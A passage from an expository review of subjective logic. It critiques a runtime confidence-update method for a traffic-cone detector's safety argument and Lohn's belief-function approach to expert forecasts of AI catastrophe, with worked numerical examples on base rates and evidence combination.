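The fog record should get a larger share of the failure, and ignoring this makes the two conditions look more alike than they are.

### Confidence in a safety argument

Engineers use such results in an assurance argument, a structured case that a system is safe. Herd and colleagues assign an opinion to each claim, assumption and piece of evidence in the argument. Deduction carries confidence from a premise to a conclusion, fusion combines different evidence for the same claim, and AND and OR combine different claims. Someone must supply the two conditional opinions for each deduction, often by judgement, so the final figure can look more objective than it is.

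*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* adds evidence from a system in operation. Its example is a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in testing, which gives a belief of 0.956. In simulated driving, a monitor checks ten frames at a time and records a violation when the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. The method first adds the new evidence by cumulative fusion, then moves part of the belief to disbelief as a penalty for any violations.

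With one violation in ten frames, the belief in a violation is 1/12. If the penalty moves that share of the belief in the claim, the belief falls from 0.956 to 0.876, while counting alone would leave it at 0.956. After ten such groups of frames, belief would be about 0.41 with the penalty, even though 90 per cent of the frames had passed the check, and 0.954 with counting alone.

The sharp fall is deliberate, because the method is meant to respond promptly to danger rather than follow Bayes' rule. The method works as an alarm, but the resulting belief no longer estimates how often the detector succeeds. The counts also have different units, since the original evidence is counted in cones and the new evidence in frames. The simulations show belief falling after violations and recovering slowly, but they include no Bayesian baseline. A suitable baseline would let the failure rate change over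 time, so that recent failures could outweigh a long good record.

### Forecasts without a base rate

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends belief functions for expert forecasts of catastrophes caused by AI, which have no trials to count. Lohn asks experts for three numbers that sum to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. These correspond to b, d and u, but the method has no base rate.

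The three numbers can help show what people disagree about. In a study Lohn discusses, a sceptical group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. He shows that both groups could have the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics had a disbelief of 0.4995 and the concerned group only 0.0015. They would then disagree about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the groups for their belief and disbelief, so this is only a possibility.

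Lohn calculates probability as b/(b + d), which ignores uncertainty. If an expert assigns 0.15 to belief, 0 to disbelief and 0.85 to uncertainty, the formula gives a probability of 1, although she is mostly ignorant. With a base rate of 0.01, the projected probability would be 0.1585.

The missing base rate also matters when he combines experts. If two experts give probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20 for a catastrophe, with no uncertainty, Dempster's rule gives a combined probability of 0.042. Suppose their evidence is independent. If both started at 1/2, each has evidence against a catastrophe, and Bayes' rule also gives 0.042. If both started at 0.01, each has strong evidence for a catastrophe, and Bayes' rule gives 0.81.

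Lohn acknowledges that different combination rules can give strange and varied results. He says his main aim is to help people think and communicate about risk, not to make forecasts more accurate, and he doesn't test accuracy. His suggestion to ask experts separately about the evidence for and against a catastrophe doesn't depend on any of these formulas.
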